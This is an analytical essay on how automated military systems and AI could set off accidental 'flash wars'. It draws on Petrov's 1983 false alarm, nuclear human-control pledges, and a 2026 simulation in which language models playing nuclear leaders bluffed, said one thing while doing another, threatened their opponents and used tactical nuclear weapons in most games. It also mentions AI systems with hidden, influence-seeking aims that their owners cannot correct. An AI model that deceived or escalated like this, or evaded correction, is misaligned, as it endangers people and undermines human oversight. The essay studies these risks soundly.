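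Rivals could agree in advance on a pause, but each would have to trust the other in the middle of a crisis. CNAS uses the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to show how a lack of trust makes such alarms worse. The Soviet Union had a hotline to Washington, but Soviet officers would have learned nothing by using it to ask whether the United States had launched missiles, because Washington would have said no either way. Shared evidence, such as independent radar data, would be more useful than a promise.

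### How fast a war could move

In the physical world, weapons take time to arrive. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that missiles might take 20 minutes to reach their targets and that a missile exchange might last several hours. A ground invasion would take days at least. He thinks a fully automated "hyperwar" may be 30 or 40 years away, mostly because armies adopt new ways of fighting slowly. He makes an exception for cyberspace, where attacks can take down infrastructure in seconds.

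If each response is twice as large as the last, an exchange grows a hundredfold in about seven rounds. This takes more than two hours if each round lasts 20 minutes, but only seven seconds if each round lasts one second.

Two hours would be enough for leaders to talk to each other, but they may have only minutes. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them before the first enemy warhead lands, so it would have to decide within the warhead's flight time.

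A short automated clash could also start a war that unfolds more slowly. Suppose two countries' cyber defences attack each other's networks for a minute, and one of them accidentally disables part of a system that warns of nuclear attack. The leaders on that side might conclude that the enemy is blinding them before a first strike. People would make every decision from then on, but they would be responding to an event that nobody planned. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, lists errors that an opponent mistakes for deliberate hostility as one of the main ways automation can lead to escalation.

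Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers, wrote a fictional history based on a similar idea. In it, American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in May 2024, although neither side has used fully autonomous weapons. The story is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but it shows that a flash war could happen even if people give the final order.

### Reasons to keep people in control

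Leaders have strong reasons not to hand decisions about war to AI systems, since they would be held responsible for the outcome and might die in the war. Scharre describes US officers as sceptical of machines that make mistakes. He adds that a person can follow an instruction such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", while a program may not interpret it correctly in an unfamiliar situation. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report by a research organisation that serves the US Navy, considered common fears about military AI overstated because they ignored the larger process through which armies use weapons.

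Competition puts pressure on armed forces to make decisions faster, even if the decisions are worse. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if rivals used machines whose decisions were worse but faster. According to the Kroc Institute, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced in January a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". The strategy adds to the pressure for speed, though it does not commit the armed forces to removing people from decisions to attack.

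Scharre rejects the claim that countries are already in an AI arms race, but in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he warns that believing in one could lead them to cut corners on testing. Untested systems make more of the mistakes that start a flash war, so this matters even if no army ever deploys a fully automated force. Testing also has limits. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that nobody could train for, test or foresee how two adversaries' autonomous systems would interact.

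### Stanislav Petrov and the value of disbelief

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had orders to report an attack to his superiors. He knew the system was new and might not work, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars detected no missiles. Petrov reported a malfunction, though he later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

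Petrov helped because he was willing to disbelieve the machine and depart from his orders. In one version of Critch's flash war, each country relies on officers who have public instructions to retaliate against any attack the detection system reports. One false alarm starts the war, just as it does in the version without people. Having a human operator likewise made no difference in 2003, when a Patriot operator accepted a false identification.

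Suppose two rivals together get one convincing false alarm every ten years. The chance of an accidental war then depends heavily on how often somebody stops it:

| Share of false alarms that people stop | Average time until an accidental war | Chance of such a war within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None: retaliation is automatic | 10 years | 99% |
| 90% | 100 years | 39% |
| 99% | 1,000 years | 5% |

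We cannot tell from Petrov's case which row is closest to the truth. He might have been unusual, or his superiors might also have prevented a retaliatory strike if he had reported an attack. Even if people had caught 20 false alarms out of 20, their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as one in seven. The record is also biased towards successes, because a failure might leave nobody to study it.

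A language model might have reasoned its way to Petrov's conclusion, but Scharre replies that nobody can check how reliably it would do so, because there are no examples of surprise nuclear attacks to train or test it on. He would instead give AI the narrower job of producing arguments that an alarm is false, for example that someone may have loaded a training tape. A mistake in that role could delay a response to a real attack, but it could not start a war by itself.

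### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, a model announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

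In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose to give in, though some reduced the violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when given a deadline.

Most of this escalation was deliberate strategy. The models wrote down what they expected their opponents to do, bluffed, and made threats to change the other side's behaviour. By the earlier test, such moves show strategic intent. But Payne also built in an accident rule that sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one. This happened in 86% of the games, so some of the escalation was accidental.

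The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of speed, since the game paused until each model finished thinking. Twenty-one games among three models are also too few to show how models in general behave, and the models had nothing real to lose. A model that treats the exercise as a contest may escalate to win, as a board game player might. The 95% figure also does not measure the risk of war, which depends in part on whether any state would let a model choose. The results are more useful as an argument against giving a model that choice, or against relying heavily on its advice when time is short.

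### Commitments on nuclear weapons

Four of the five long-established nuclear powers have publicly endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

| State | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | Defence Department policy in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review |
| United Kingdom and France | Public statements similar to the US policy |
| China | Joint affirmation by Presidents Xi and Biden in November 2024 |
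| Russia | Had not joined the others when Scharre gave his interview |

None of these is a treaty. The US policy and the affirmation with China both date from the Biden administration, and neither binds a later president. Scharre wants all five states to make a joint statement and then explain what it means in practice.

Checking compliance would be hard. Inspectors can count missile silos, but human control depends on software and procedures that no state wants to show a rival, because they might reveal weaknesses. Scharre still thinks the commitments have some value. A state that considers automated launch foolish will avoid it whatever others do, so it gives up nothing by promising not to use it.

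The commitments on nuclear launches also cover a narrow part of the problem. A president can make the final decision and still depend on machines for the facts. In the 1980s the Soviet Union ran a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise US attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. Intelligence officers earned credit for sending reports, so they sent bad ones. An AI system that summarised such reports could mislead a leader even if it had no control over weapons. The commitments also don't restrict the cyber defences or conventional drones that might start the crisis.

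### The premises in dispute

People who disagree about these scenarios mostly disagree about a few specific premises:

- **Retaliation.** Will states always keep a person who is free to reject a machine's warning? If so, a flash war is most likely in cyberspace or in small local clashes.
- **Spillover.** Can a clash of that kind push leaders into a larger war before they find out what happened?
- **Control of firms.** Would automated firms pursue goals that their owners cannot correct, and would governments lose the power to stop them?
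- **Hidden aims.** Does training produce systems that seek influence, and can developers detect them?
- **Dependence.** Will people still be able to supply food, power and medicine if the automation fails?

Settling the dispute over hidden aims requires research on AI systems themselves. Dependence is easier to investigate, because a government can switch off the automation in one port or hospital for a day and see how well the staff manage.
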